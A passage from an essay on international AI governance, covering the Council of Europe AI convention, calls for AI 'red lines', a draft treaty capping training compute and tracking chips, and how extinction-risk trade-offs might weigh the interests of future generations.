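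A treaty on AI could be quicker than a constitutional convention, because it would also protect its negotiators. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets countries exempt national security. A year later, more than 200 prominent people called for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that no AI developer or user may cross. By early December 2026, the United States and China had published no such lines.

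Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a much more detailed draft agreement in November 2025. Under their plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, track AI chips, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Inspectors would verify compliance, since the parties would not trust one another. The researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

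A fixed limit would also weaken as AI methods improved. If the computing needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce what once took 2.7 × 10²⁵. The treaty would need a permanent body that could lower the limit, so even a single-issue agreement requires some of the standing authority that Gardiner recommends.

Whoever sets the limit must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a moderate limit reduces the risk of extinction from 10 to 2 per cent, and a stricter one reduces it to 0.5 per cent but delays medical advances by ten years. As in Bostrom's model, governments that count only the living might choose the moderate limit to avoid the delay. If they also counted future people, the further reduction of 1.5 percentage points could easily justify the delay. A representative of future generations could bring those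 people's interests into the decision if given a vote on the limit, or at least the right to make governments explain their choice.
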